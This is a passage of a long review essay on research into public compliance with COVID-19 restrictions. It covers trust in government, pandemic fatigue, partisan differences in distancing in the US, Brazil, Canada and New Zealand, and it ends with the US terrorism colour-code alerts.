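Bargain and Aminjonov compared long-standing levels of trust, while Aghajanian and colleagues studied the loss of trust after an economic shock. The second approach needs a stronger assumption, that a region's past dependence on construction affected movement in 2020 only through mistrust. Those regions may have differed in other ways, such as having fewer jobs to travel to. Bargain and Aminjonov's comparison is more direct, so it deserves more weight. But neither study could show why people stayed at home, and some of what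 looks like compliance in phone data may be self-protection by people who expected little from their government.

### When trust makes people feel safe

Trust might make people less careful. In *The paradox of trust*, Wong and Jensen (2020) studied this possibility in Singapore between January and April 2020, using social media and online focus groups. Trust in the government was high, and the government tried to keep people alert by stressing how serious the situation was. People still saw little risk, and some did not follow official guidance.

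IPUR's *What can we learn about our risk behaviour* (2020), a summary from the Singapore research institute where Jensen works, describes how focus-group members understood social distancing. They met small groups of close friends instead of avoiding gatherings, and felt that they were managing the risk. When someone suggested that one of the friends might have the virus, they said they were willing to take that risk. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *COVID-19 and the double-edged sword of trust*, participants gave the government's openness as a reason for feeling safe. On 7 April the government closed most workplaces and moved schools online.

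Wong and Jensen call their assessment preliminary, and focus groups cannot show how common such attitudes were or whether trust caused them. The wider evidence does not suggest that trust usually makes people complacent. Devine and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.04 between trust and perceived risk (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.12), so a large negative effect is unlikely on average.

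Trust in other people can also make going out feel safer. *Coronagraben in Switzerland* found that movement during the national lockdown fell 7 percentage points less in cantons where people generally trusted others. People there may have expected strangers to keep their distance and wash their hands. This finding concerns social trust rather than political trust, so it does not contradict Bargain and Aminjonov's result.

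*Risk-driven or authority-based?* found that in China, trust in the government and in experts weakened the link between how much risk people perceived and how far they complied. The article explains this mainly by suggesting that trust made people less careful. But the same result could appear if trusting people followed the rules whether or not they felt at risk. In that case, trust would be particularly useful against an unseen threat, because it would keep people complying even when they felt no danger.

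### Obedience or caution?

Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, estimated how much of the fall in American shopping came from legal orders and how much from people's own caution. They used phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million businesses between March and mid-May 2020. Visits reached their lowest point in April, about 60% below their level at the start of March.

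Officials issued stay-at-home orders because the virus was spreading, and its spread also frightened customers. A simple comparison of places with and without orders suggested that the orders had cut visits to businesses by about half, but this figure included the effect of fear. To separate the two effects, Goolsbee and Syverson compared businesses in the same commuting area but on different sides of a state or county boundary. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under an order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa were not.

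Businesses on both sides of such boundaries lost most of their customers, and those under an order lost only slightly more. The orders explained about 7 points of the 60-percentage-point drop. The timing supports this estimate, since visits had dropped considerably before most orders took effect. Visits fell by about 8% when the orders began and rose by only about 5% when states and counties lifted them.

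Customers also behaved as if they were avoiding infection. They moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry, and visits fell further in counties with more Covid-19 deaths. Taken at face value, the link with local deaths would account for about half of the total decline. The orders did shift trade from bars and restaurants to food shops, and from "nonessential" to "essential" businesses.

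The method may understate governments' influence. An order in Illinois could have alarmed shoppers in Iowa, and the comparison would then have missed part of the order's effect. The method also counts people who followed official advice before it became law as acting voluntarily. The data cover only visits to businesses, so they cannot show whether the orders stopped people from meeting at home.

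Even with these reservations, some of the fall in movement was voluntary caution, not obedience to the law. That caution depended partly on trust, because most customers knew of the local deaths only from reports, and those who stayed away must have believed those reports. A government that acts before a danger has killed anyone nearby can expect less voluntary caution, so its orders would have to achieve more by themselves.

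Syverson does not conclude that lockdowns were pointless. In an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where he teaches, he argues that people take precautions only until the inconvenience outweighs the benefit to themselves, without fully counting the harm of infecting others. A healthy student with little to fear from the virus could therefore have rationally decided to keep going to bars. To stay at home, that student needed a legal order, some concern for other people, or enough trust in health officials to believe that going out would endanger others.

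## Do people tire of restrictions?

People who stay at home willingly in March may be going out again by June, even if the virus is still spreading. Pandemic fatigue is a gradual loss of motivation to follow protective rules during a pandemic. If motivation fades quickly, restrictions will work for only a short time, so a government has reason to save them for the worst weeks.

### The argument for waiting

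This reasoning influenced the British government in March 2020, when infections were rising and ministers had not yet ordered a lockdown. In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the psychologist Stephen Reicher attributed the initial delay to fears of "behavioural fatigue". He linked these fears to a wider approach known as "nudge", which he said treats the public as too irrational to reason with and tries to steer its choices instead.

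The idea came back twice that year, according to Reicher and Drury's *Pandemic fatigue?* (2021). In October it was a reason to put off a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown that the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) had called for on 21 September. In December it was a reason to loosen the rules over Christmas.

The scientific support for behavioural fatigue was weak. SAGE conceded that the evidence on quarantine was "not strong" and that it had no comparable evidence for social distancing, though it thought the effect was intuitive. Robert West, who served on SPI-B, SAGE's group of behavioural scientists, thought that no such concept exists in behavioural science, according to *Government delayed lockdown over fears of 'behavioural fatigue'* (Wood, 2020). After Boris Johnson, the prime minister at the time, brought up fatigue in his evidence to the Inquiry, even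 the Behavioural Insights Team, which began as the government's "nudge unit", said the decision-making was at odds with behavioural science.

The Inquiry's report on these decisions, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, November 2025), criticises how ministers got their behavioural advice. The Cabinet Office and 10 Downing Street had their own behavioural teams alongside SPI-B, and Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the Inquiry, found that this sometimes led to a lack of accountability for advice. Her example is the advice on behavioural fatigue, but her criticism is about accountability and would stand even if people do tire of restrictions.

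According to her statement on the day of publication, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. Fear of fatigue cannot account for all of these deaths, since Hallett mainly blames the four UK governments for failing to appreciate how serious the threat was. But she also thinks that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary, and that a September circuit breaker might have done the same for the November lockdown. If so, waiting may have kept people under restrictions for longer and given them more time to tire of them.

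### What happened to distancing and masks

*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) is the most extensive test of the idea. It covers March to December 2020, before vaccination began. It uses 238,797 answers to online surveys in 14 countries, ten of them European, and Google's phone-location data for 124 countries. The surveys asked how often in the past week people had worn a mask, avoided going out or avoided gatherings because of the virus.

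People may go out more because a lockdown has ended rather than because they have tired of restrictions, so the researchers used an Oxford database of government policies to adjust for the strictness of each country's rules. Their baseline was the first 30 days after a country's first compulsory measure. The table shows how far behaviour had moved from that baseline in the sixth month, when distancing was at its lowest, and in the last month of data. The last month was the eighth for the survey data and the ninth for the phone data.

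| Behaviour | Sixth month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings (five-point scale) | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out (five-point scale) | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Time spent at home (percentage points) | −6.8 | −6.0 |
| Visits to shops and places of recreation (percentage points) | +19.3 | +15.6 |
| Wearing a mask (five-point scale) | +0.73 | +0.99 |

Distancing declined more and more slowly, then recovered slightly. At its lowest, self-reported distancing was 15% below the baseline. Phone data showed a larger decline. By then, people were cutting trips to shops and places of recreation by only a little more than half as much as they initially had under equally strict rules. The recovery reversed between 15% and 19% of the decline, depending on the measure.

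The decline occurred in every region with enough data, in rich and poor countries, among men and women, and in all age groups. A government should expect people to distance less carefully in the sixth month than in the first. But these figures show no sign of the public suddenly giving up after a few weeks, which would have justified delaying a lockdown.

### Why the two moved in opposite directions

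Petherick and colleagues argue that distancing gets harder over time while wearing a mask gets easier. Missing one family dinner is a small sacrifice, but missing every dinner for six months can leave a person lonely, and staying at home may also mean losing income. A mask is uncomfortable at first, but most people get used to it, much as they got used to seat belts. If people had grown tired of rules in general, they should have become careless about masks too.

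The comparison is imperfect because mask-wearing could have increased even among people who were tired of it. Shops had few masks to sell in the first weeks, and official advice about them later became clearer and more consistent. Once most people on a bus wore masks, the others may have felt obliged to. Police and shopkeepers may also have become stricter about masks, but the researchers had no data on enforcement.

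Distancing may also have declined because the danger seemed to have passed. To test this, the researchers adjusted for whether national deaths were rising, how often people searched for "COVID" on Google, and the weather. This reduced the decline in reported distancing from 15% to 12%, and the declines in the phone data from about 45% to about 35%, so these factors explain roughly a fifth of the decline. They explain much more of the recovery, which in the surveys shrank from 18% of the lost ground to 5% after the adjustment. People seem to have become careful again in the autumn largely because the virus had come back.

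The trend in deaths is only a rough guide to how frightened people are, so a fifth may be too low. People with chronic illnesses, who had the most to fear from the virus, kept up distancing better than others, and the gap grew to 0.19 points on the five-point scale by the seventh month. But a general belief that the danger had passed should also have made people wear masks less, and Europeans wore them more often even during the comparatively safe summer. People may instead have become confident that they could go out without catching the virus.

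Trust in institutions such as the government and the courts made little difference to how quickly distancing declined in the 50 countries with suitable data. The greater compliance that Bargain and Aminjonov found in Europe's high-trust regions in March 2020 may therefore have lasted only for the first weeks.

People distanced less at first in countries where they generally trusted strangers, as they had in the trusting Swiss cantons, but their distancing declined more slowly until the gap with low-trust countries closed. By the seventh month, trips to shops and places of recreation had risen by 15.5 points more in low-trust countries than in high-trust ones. Levi's theory of contingent consent would predict this, since people had to count on strangers to keep their distance too.

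### Unwilling or unable?

Reicher and Drury, who both advised the government through SPI-B, think the idea of fatigue misrepresents what happened in Britain. They wrote in January 2021 that about 90% or more of people were following the rules on hygiene, distancing and masks most of the time, although many were suffering financially and psychologically. Polls showed people thought others were complying much less. Reicher and Drury attribute this gap to the attention given to raves and house parties, which are easier to remember than a neighbour sitting quietly at home. They warn that this mistaken impression could reduce compliance.

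Self-isolation was the exception. The psychologists Reicher and Drury put full compliance at only about 18% among people who were infected or had been in contact with someone who was. This was an early estimate, and the longer series of British surveys later gave a higher figure. Reicher and Drury blame the low compliance on a lack of money, space and practical help. During the first lockdown, the most deprived people were six times more likely than the most affluent to leave home and three times less likely to self-isolate, but just as motivated to do so.

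Compliance can stay high even as distancing declines. On Petherick and colleagues' five-point scale, distancing averaged 4.24 in the first month. A 15% fall brings that to about 3.6, a level at which people on average still avoid others more often than not. Someone who followed the rules "most of the time" in both April and September could easily have seen more friends in September.

The surveys also asked different questions. Petherick and colleagues measured how often people avoided company, whereas Reicher and Drury wrote about whether people followed the rules. When British pubs reopened in the summer of 2020, Johnson told people that going to one was doing their "patriotic best". Anyone who took this advice distanced less without breaking a rule. The adjustment for the strictness of the rules should account for the reopening, but not for the encouragement. Part of what looks like fatigue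 in the international data may therefore be people doing what their governments suggested.

Lack of means can explain why some people distanced less from the start, but it does not explain the later decline in distancing well. In the first month, people in low-income countries cut their visits to shops and places of recreation by 16.3 points less than people in high-income countries. By the sixth month, these visits had risen by 14.7 points in low-income countries and 21.5 points in high-income ones. If dwindling savings had forced people out of their homes, the rise should have been larger in low-income countries. Employed and unemployed people also followed much the same path.

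The surveys only partly test Reicher and Drury's argument, because they did not ask about income, and people who cut back less on contact at the start had fewer precautions to drop later. They also did not cover self-isolation, where the case that practical obstacles reduced compliance is strongest. Reicher and Drury are probably right that money and space mattered more than motivation for people who had to isolate, and that most of the British public followed most of the rules. But people in general did become less strict about avoiding one another, and poverty was not the main reason.

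### Measuring fatigue itself

Researchers have used the term "pandemic fatigue" for both feeling tired of restrictions and complying with them less, but a drop in distancing does not show that anyone feels tired. *Expressions of pandemic fatigue on digital platforms* notes that the World Health Organization's European office defined pandemic fatigue as demotivation, along with complacency, alienation and hopelessness, while other researchers have defined it as declining compliance. One study used changes in people's protective measures as a proxy for fatigue. Fatigue cannot explain a decline in compliance if it is defined as that decline.

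*Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* measures the feeling separately, using a scale that covers weariness with the recommended behaviour and a loss of motivation to follow it or keep up with information about the pandemic. In surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, those who felt more fatigued reported following the recommendations less. However, it is unclear whether fatigue reduced compliance, because people who have already stopped following the advice may say they are tired of it as an excuse.

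An online experiment with 1,584 people addressed this problem by changing participants' motivation. Those made to feel more demotivated were less willing to follow health advice. This makes it likely that fatigue can reduce compliance, but the experiment altered motivation rather than exhaustion, and less motivated people would be expected to intend to do less. It also measured only intentions, which the British surveys on isolation suggest are an unreliable guide to behaviour.

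*The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* summarises work by Jørgensen and colleagues, who surveyed people in seven European countries and the United States in 2020 and 2021. Fatigue with the restrictions increased over time and with the strictness of the rules. It also increased when the pandemic became less severe, which suggests that people find the same sacrifice more tiring when it seems less necessary.

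Fatigue may also damage people's relationship with the political system. *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* followed individuals in four Western democracies during the first year of the pandemic. As people felt more burdened by Covid-19 and sensed more strongly that society's shared norms were breaking down, they became less satisfied with their political system. They were also more likely to believe and share misinformation, to agree with populist ideas, and to feel what the researchers call a "need for chaos". Support for democracy and solidarity with other people did not decline.

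Because the researchers compared people with their own earlier answers, lasting differences in personality cannot explain the results. But someone who has turned against the government for another reason may then find its rules harder to bear. The burden could also have come from illness or a lost job rather than from the restrictions. Even so, a government that tracks only compliance could miss this discontent, because people may keep following rules that are turning them against the authorities.

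### The rule, its cost or the danger?

The evidence that people tire of rules as such is weak, since mask-wearing kept increasing for as long as the surveys lasted. A better explanation is that people tire of burdensome rules, since distancing declined but mask-wearing did not, and fatigue was higher under stricter restrictions. A reduced sense of danger probably also contributed. It would explain why fatigue rose as the pandemic eased and why people with chronic illnesses stayed more careful, but it does not easily explain why mask-wearing increased in a quiet summer.

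These explanations call for different responses. People who think the danger has passed need a reason to believe that it has not, while people worn out by isolation may need a rest, although it is uncertain whether a rest helps. Petherick and colleagues note that psychological distress in Britain had returned to its pre-pandemic level by September 2020, shortly before distancing recovered in many countries, so an easier summer may have helped people resume distancing. But they also cite experiments in which a break made an unpleasant experience feel worse, because people had to get used to it again.

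To separate the causes, researchers would need to interview the same people every few weeks about how tired they feel, how dangerous they think the virus is and how much hardship the rules are causing them, then compare the answers with movement data from their phones. If distancing declined among people whose fear had not changed, declining fear could not be the reason. Petherick and colleagues' surveys sampled different people each time, did not measure fatigue, and did not measure fear repeatedly.

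Regional restrictions, such as the tiers England used in the autumn of 2020, could also help. Researchers could compare areas on either side of a boundary, as Goolsbee and Syverson did, where people face much the same danger under different rules.

The most direct test would be to keep a rule in place but make it cheaper to follow, for instance by replacing lost wages in some areas before others. If compliance recovered in the areas that got the money first, people there had been tired of losing money rather than of the rule itself.

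## When does compliance split by party?

The worldwide decline in distancing during 2020 is an average that can hide differences between supporters of different parties. In the United States, President Donald Trump and other Republican officials sometimes played the virus down, while leading Democrats stressed how serious it was.

Gollwitzer, Martel and colleagues (2020), in *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes*, used the movements of 15 million smartphones a day to compare distancing in about 3,000 counties between March and May 2020. Counties that voted for Donald Trump over Hillary Clinton in the 2016 presidential election distanced 14% less. According to a Johns Hopkins review of the study, published under the same title, movement and visits to non-essential services fell by an average of 38% in Clinton counties and 24% in Trump counties, so the 14%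 is a difference in percentage points.

A county's vote predicted distancing better than its case numbers, population density, income, or racial and age mix. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, the partisan gap grew over time, and it persisted under stay-at-home orders.

### Party or place?

County data cannot prove that party caused the gap. As with Europe's high-trust regions, an average does not show which residents stayed at home, and some people in a Trump-voting county are Democrats or never vote. Suppose rural people of both parties cut their movement by 24% and city people of both parties by 38%. If the rural counties voted for Trump and the urban ones for Clinton, the phone data would show the same 14-point gap even though party had no effect.

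Gollwitzer and colleagues adjusted for many such differences, but Johns Hopkins points out that the adjustments were crude. People in some counties have to travel further for food, and the study accounted for state rules but not city or county ones. The vote may also be a proxy for something else, such as distrust of authority.

Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020), in *Polarization and Public Health*, first worked out which differences in behaviour would be reasonable. In their model, a person who has not caught the virus keeps going out until

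benefit of one more outing = β × i × L

where β is how infectious the disease is, i is the share of people who currently have it, and L is the loss the person would suffer by catching it. Two people may therefore behave differently because one of them would lose more income by staying in, lives where the virus is rarer, or is young and healthy. None of this is wasteful. But when two otherwise similar people disagree about the risk, the cautious one gives up valuable outings while the other keeps making trivial ones. Society could have had the same amount of distancing at a lower cost.

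In the model, this loss grows with the square of the gap in perceived risk, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss at roughly $2.7 billion a year for the United States, or about $8 a person. The estimate includes only the loss from the wrong people taking precautions, not from any extra illness.

To account for reasonable differences in behaviour, they used phone data to compare counties within the same state, adjusting for local infections and deaths, stay-at-home orders, density, age, income, occupations and the weather. Adjusting for state policy reduced the party gap only slightly, but the other adjustments reduced it more, so part of the original gap reflected where people lived. In the week of 6 April, a county where 81% had voted for Trump still had 11.5% more visits to shops, restaurants and other public places than one where 41% had, and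 in the week of 11 May it had 15.2% more. The same comparison for 2019 showed no such gap. However, the pattern did not hold up within the more Republican half of counties.

These percentages can make the party gap look larger than it was. People in very Republican counties cut their visits almost as much as people in very Democratic ones. By the April week, visits nationwide had fallen by 64% since January, and the party gap equaled only 6.5% of that fall. In the May week, it equaled 15%.

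Allcott and colleagues also surveyed 2,000 Americans in early April, so they didn't have to infer individual behavior from county averages. After adjusting for differences such as age and income, they found that strong Democrats reported cutting their contact with other people by 72.1% and strong Republicans by 67.8%. The two groups disagreed more about the chance of catching the virus without any distancing, which strong Democrats put at 60.5% and strong Republicans at 49.6%.

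People sometimes give the answer that flatters their party without quite believing it. To test for this, the researchers offered a random half of the sample a chance to win money for accurately forecasting new cases in April. The offer did not narrow the party gap, so the disagreement was probably sincere. Strong Democrats expected about 231,000 new cases and strong Republicans about 174,000, while the actual number was about 902,000.

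Democrats and Republicans differed far more in their support for restrictions than in their behaviour, as measured by phone movement data. *Political Identity Over Personal Impact* cites a May 2020 poll in which 92% of Democrats, but only 35% of Republicans, opposed reopening the economy immediately.

### Do leaders cause the split?

If people use trust in leaders as a shortcut for judging an unseen danger, compliance should diverge between supporters of different parties when their leaders disagree about it. Americans who trusted Trump complied less, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish who influenced whom. Researchers can test this better by measuring whether behaviour changes just after a leader speaks, or by randomly assigning which leader's message people receive.

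American governors began urging people to stay at home on different days in March 2020. Grossman, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Political partisanship influences behavioral responses to governors' recommendations for COVID-19 prevention*, used Twitter to date each governor's first such message and measured how long phones in 3,100 counties stayed at home. They compared the change after a governor's message with the change over the same days in counties whose governor had not yet sent one. Time at home had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand, which makes it more likely that the message caused the difference.

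On average, the message added 10.4 minutes a day at home, about as much as the formal order that usually followed. It added 21.2 minutes in counties that had voted for Clinton and 10.0 minutes in counties that had voted for Trump. The increases were closer in percentage terms, at about 4% and 3%.

The split came from states with Republican governors, where the message added 28.6 minutes in a typical Democratic county and 3.7 in a typical Republican one. Under Democratic governors, Democratic and Republican counties responded about equally.

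Democratic counties responded more to Republican governors than Republican counties did, so people were not simply following their own party's politicians. Grossman and colleagues suggest that Republican governors who raised the alarm were especially convincing to Democrats because they were breaking with their national party. Republican voters in the same states heard their governor warn them while their president reassured them.

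The typical Democratic governor urged people to stay at home six or seven days before ordering it, but the typical Republican governor did so only one day before. The researchers adjusted for the orders, but the effects of two announcements a day apart are hard to separate, which makes this result less certain in the Republican-led states, where the split appeared.

In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro publicly dismissed the risks of Covid-19 and advised against isolation. *More than Words* (Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, 2023) examines how people's behaviour changed afterwards, using location data from about 60 million devices, credit card spending and election results. According to a summary by Ajzenman and Cavalcanti, the method controls for lasting differences between municipalities and for anything that affected the whole country on a given day, such as national news about deaths.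 It therefore isolates how much behaviour in places that had backed Bolsonaro in the 2018 election diverged from behaviour elsewhere after he spoke.

Ajzenman and colleagues found no significant divergence between pro-Bolsonaro municipalities and others before Bolsonaro spoke. Afterwards, distancing weakened and card spending immediately rose in the pro-Bolsonaro municipalities. The effect came mainly from places with better access to the media, more active Twitter accounts and more evangelical Christians, who were an important part of his electorate.

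These data also describe places rather than individuals, so they do not prove that Bolsonaro's voters were the people who went out. But the residents' values and jobs did not change overnight, so they cannot easily explain the timing of the change. News coverage seems to have had a similar influence in the United States. Allcott and colleagues cite three studies in which people's exposure to news sources that played down the virus was close to random, and those with more exposure distanced less.

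*Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that gave the same proposals different sponsors. In August 2020, the researchers surveyed 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person read one of two plans, randomly attributed to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both or non-partisan experts. One plan aimed mainly to keep case numbers down, with severe restrictions and an 18-month lockdown. The other gave more weight to economic recovery, with fewer restrictions and a six-month lockdown.

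In the seven countries studied, people supported the same plan more when their own side proposed it than when the other side did. Plans from experts or from both sides together won broader support than plans from one side. The United States was not unusually divided. The benefit of a neutral or joint sponsor was nearly twice as large in Sweden as the seven-country average.

Because sponsors were assigned at random, respondents' existing values cannot explain why the sponsor's identity mattered. However, the experiment measured support for a proposed plan, and the American evidence suggests that parties may differ much more in support than in compliance. Feelings about the sponsor accounted for only about 4% of the variation in support that other factors left unexplained.

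Experts can bridge a party divide only if they aren't split by party themselves. In *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople*, Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) found that political ideology predicted what American critical care doctors believed about Covid-19 treatments, as it did for the general public. The differences were associated with which partisan cable news people preferred, not with how much scientific research they had seen.

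### Agreement in Canada and New Zealand

Research on party splits in compliance is concentrated in the United States and Europe. *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a systematic review, found only nine studies that met its criteria. Four were American, and none came from Africa, Asia, Latin America or Oceania. This narrow coverage could easily lead readers to conclude that a party split is inevitable.

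In Canada there was hardly any split at first. For *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020) read all 1,260 tweets mentioning Covid-19 that federal members of parliament posted from January to late March 2020. Members of the three main national parties promoted distancing and handwashing in roughly equal proportions, and none said people were exaggerating the danger.

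The public agreed across party lines as well. In a survey of 2,499 Canadians in early April, supporters of the Liberals, the Conservatives and the left-wing New Democratic Party did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the virus was or how much they distanced, after adjustment for ideology and background. Merkley and colleagues report that the party differences were very small even before the adjustment for ideology, which could have hidden a gap because Conservatives tend to be more right-wing.

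This comparison cannot prove that agreement among politicians caused agreement among the public. Canadian conservatives may simply be less suspicious of government than American ones, and their representatives may have agreed with the Liberals because their voters already did. The survey also took place only a few weeks into the restrictions, and Merkley and colleagues warned that the parties would have to stay united as the economic costs grew.

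New Zealand shows how agreement can weaken as those costs appear. On 23 March 2020 Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern, of the centre-left Labour Party, announced one of the strictest lockdowns in the world. The announcement came during a year-long national survey of more than 40,000 people, so researchers could compare answers from before and after it. On a scale from 0 to 10, satisfaction with the government rose by 0.7 points among Labour voters and by 1.7 points among voters for the centre-right National Party, the main opposition, who had been less satisfied to start with.

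National voters' satisfaction returned to its old level after about 60 days, but Labour voters' satisfaction was still above its old level at the end of the five-month study period. National voters meanwhile became much gloomier about the economy, rating it 5.3 out of 10 just before the announcement and 4.1 about 66 days later.

The rally among opposition voters may have lasted longer than these figures imply. The researchers grouped people by how they intended to vote, or had voted, in the 2020 election. Anyone who switched from National to Labour because of the lockdown would have counted as a Labour voter, so the remaining National voters would have been more critical. The government had also lifted most of the lockdown by day 60, about when National voters' satisfaction returned to normal.

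Their disappointment did not turn into widespread refusal either. In 2021, only 11.6% of National voters were unsure about following all the health ministry's Covid-19 guidelines or unwilling to do so, compared with 2.8% of Labour voters. These figures measure stated willingness, not behaviour, but the government still had broad public consent when nearly nine in ten opposition voters said they would follow its guidelines.

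### Did values come first?

A rival explanation is that the divide started with voters rather than leaders. People who care more about personal liberty or about keeping businesses open may object to restrictions whatever politicians say. Politicians who depend on their votes then have a reason to play down the danger. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* combines the two explanations, attributing the American divide to differences in values between the parties, which their leaders' messages then reinforced.

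Canada provides some of the best evidence that values matter. Although no member of parliament was disputing the danger, consistently left-wing Canadians scored 0.87 out of 1 for how serious they thought the virus was, while consistently right-wing Canadians scored 0.71. Right-wing Canadians were also less likely to move their work, meetings and shopping online, but no less likely to avoid crowds and keep their distance in person.

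*Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages* found that early in the pandemic, American Democrats were more worried than Republicans and reported more protective behaviour. This fits either explanation, because American leaders were also disagreeing by then.

Differences in values alone don't easily explain three of the findings. Compliance diverged across Brazilian municipalities after a particular speech, the same plan gained or lost support when researchers changed the name attached to it, and Canadians with different values still behaved much alike when their politicians agreed. American partisans also disagreed about facts, such as how many people would catch the virus in April, even though people with opposite views about liberty could in principle have given the same number.

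Most plausibly, values make one side readier than the other to doubt a danger, and leaders largely determine whether that doubt becomes a party position. This would explain why Bolsonaro's words mainly affected people who already supported him. It would also mean that leaders who unite across parties can keep a split small but not remove the underlying difference in values, so the split may widen once a restriction becomes burdensome.

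### Costs and party identity

A split can also form when a measure hurts one party's supporters more than the other's, even if everyone agrees about the danger. The owner of an empty restaurant and a civil servant working from home may read the same infection figures and disagree about a lockdown. If restaurant owners mostly vote for one party and civil servants for the other, their disagreement will look partisan.

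Such costs probably do not explain most of the American split. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions* describes a survey of 6,383 American adults in which party predicted how threatened people felt and how much they supported restrictions better than losing a job or wages did. But a lockdown hurts nearly everyone, so the survey may understate how far people would divide over a rule that affects one region or industry.

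Wearing a mask is a small burden, and a similar one for everybody. *Partisan differences in health behaviors can impact respiratory disease dynamics* used surveys from the first 13 months of the American pandemic and found that, among people who had met others, 65.6% of Democrats and 54.8% of Republicans had worn a mask. By May 2021, 74.0% of Democrats and 57.1% of Republicans said they were vaccinated.

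When an easy measure divides people this much, they may be following or refusing it partly to show which side they are on. Levi's observation that Republicans grew more resistant to vaccines when Democrats endorsed them is consistent with this. Showing allegiance may have mattered as much to those who complied as to those who refused. Independents were much closer to Republicans than to Democrats, with 53.8% wearing masks and 60.7% vaccinated, so Democrats stood out.

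*A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) combined phone data with 13,334 survey responses collected between April 2020 and February 2021. It found that the party gap persisted throughout, even among people at heightened risk of dying from the virus. Older Republicans and Democrats with weak hearts had the same medical reasons to be careful, so a difference between them is hard to explain as a sensible weighing of risk.

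Death rates also differed by party. At first they were lower in states with Republican governors than in states with Democratic ones. *Associations between governor political affiliation and COVID-19 cases and deaths* found that the order had reversed by mid-July 2020, and that by the end of September the death rate was 74% higher in Republican-led states, after adjusting for factors such as population density, age and poverty. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* found that death rates the following winter were up to three times as high in Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules as in Democratic-leaning counties.

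These comparisons share the weakness of all county and state data, and they don't separate what residents did from what their governments required. The timing of deaths is stronger evidence. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* cites earlier research that found Republicans died of Covid-19 at higher rates than Democrats, especially after vaccines arrived. If Republicans had died more often only because they were older or in worse health, the gap should have been just as large before people could choose whether to be vaccinated.

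Republicans did respond to the danger, however. *Association of Republican partisanship with US citizens' mobility during the first period* (Barbalat and Franck, 2022) separated people's response to the rules from their response to deaths. People in more Republican areas moved around more than people elsewhere as governments tightened the rules, but they moved around less as deaths rose. Many of them may have distrusted officials' warnings but became careful once people were dying.

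## What do terrorism alerts show about warnings of unseen danger?

Terrorism alerts show how people respond to a warning when they have little evidence besides official statements. A terrorist plot stays hidden until it succeeds or the police uncover it, so most people have only the government's word that one exists. In an epidemic, by contrast, they eventually hear of neighbours who have fallen ill. Usually no attack follows a terrorism warning, and hardly anyone can tell whether the police stopped one, the plotters gave up or the information was wrong.

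### The American colour code

In the months after September 11, 2001, American officials issued vague warnings of further attacks. *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015) describes an FBI warning that kept 18,000 police agencies on high alert for over two months, and a spurious claim by California's governor that al-Qaeda was plotting to blow up the Golden Gate Bridge. Gordon Johndroe, who worked in the White House's Office of Homeland Security, told Grossman that people had no baseline for judging whether the threat was greater this week than last. Calls for vigilance were often ridiculed.

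In March 2002 the US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System, a five-colour scale. The Department of Homeland Security's *Citizen Guidance on the Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009) includes the following advice.

| Colour | Risk of attack | Some of the advice to citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Low | Make a family emergency plan and a supply kit |
| Blue | Guarded | Replace out-of-date supplies and report suspicious activity |
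| Yellow | Elevated | Practise alternative routes to work or school |
| Orange | High | Take care when travelling, expect delays and searches, and check on neighbours who may need help |
| Red | Severe | Be ready to take shelter or evacuate, and follow local officials' instructions |

Below the red alert level, these voluntary recommendations were mostly to prepare, be patient and keep watch. At first the public had even less guidance. The American Red Cross's *National Homeland Security Threat Levels* (2003) explains that the original guidance was mainly for government agencies, and that people across the country were asking what "yellow" meant for their families. The Red Cross wrote its own advice for them.

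The US terrorism alert level never dropped to green or blue, according to the Department of Homeland Security's list of changes. The government put the whole country on orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003, for ten days to a month each time. From August 2004 it raised the level only for particular places or industries. It used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain to the United States, and lowered the level after three days.

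Even officials often knew little about the threat behind an alert. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed federal agencies and states for its report *Homeland Security* (2004). The agencies and states generally said they had not received specific information about the threat or guidance on what to do, and many had first learned of a change in the alert level from the news media. Some states said this made it harder to give the public credible information.

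A government task force reviewed the terrorism alert system in 2009. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), task force co-chair Fran Townsend reported that the system had worked reasonably well for emergency services but had communicated poorly with the public. During the same call, a council member said that New York and Washington seemed to have been on "permanent orange" since the attacks. The chair replied that most of the country was on yellow and that orange applied to aviation. If a council member was unsure of the alert level, ordinary citizens could hardly be expected to know it.

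The task force's summary, published in Security Debrief, describes the public's response as indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. The members split evenly over whether to keep the colours, but agreed that the alert level rose more easily than it fell. They proposed that it drop automatically within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up.

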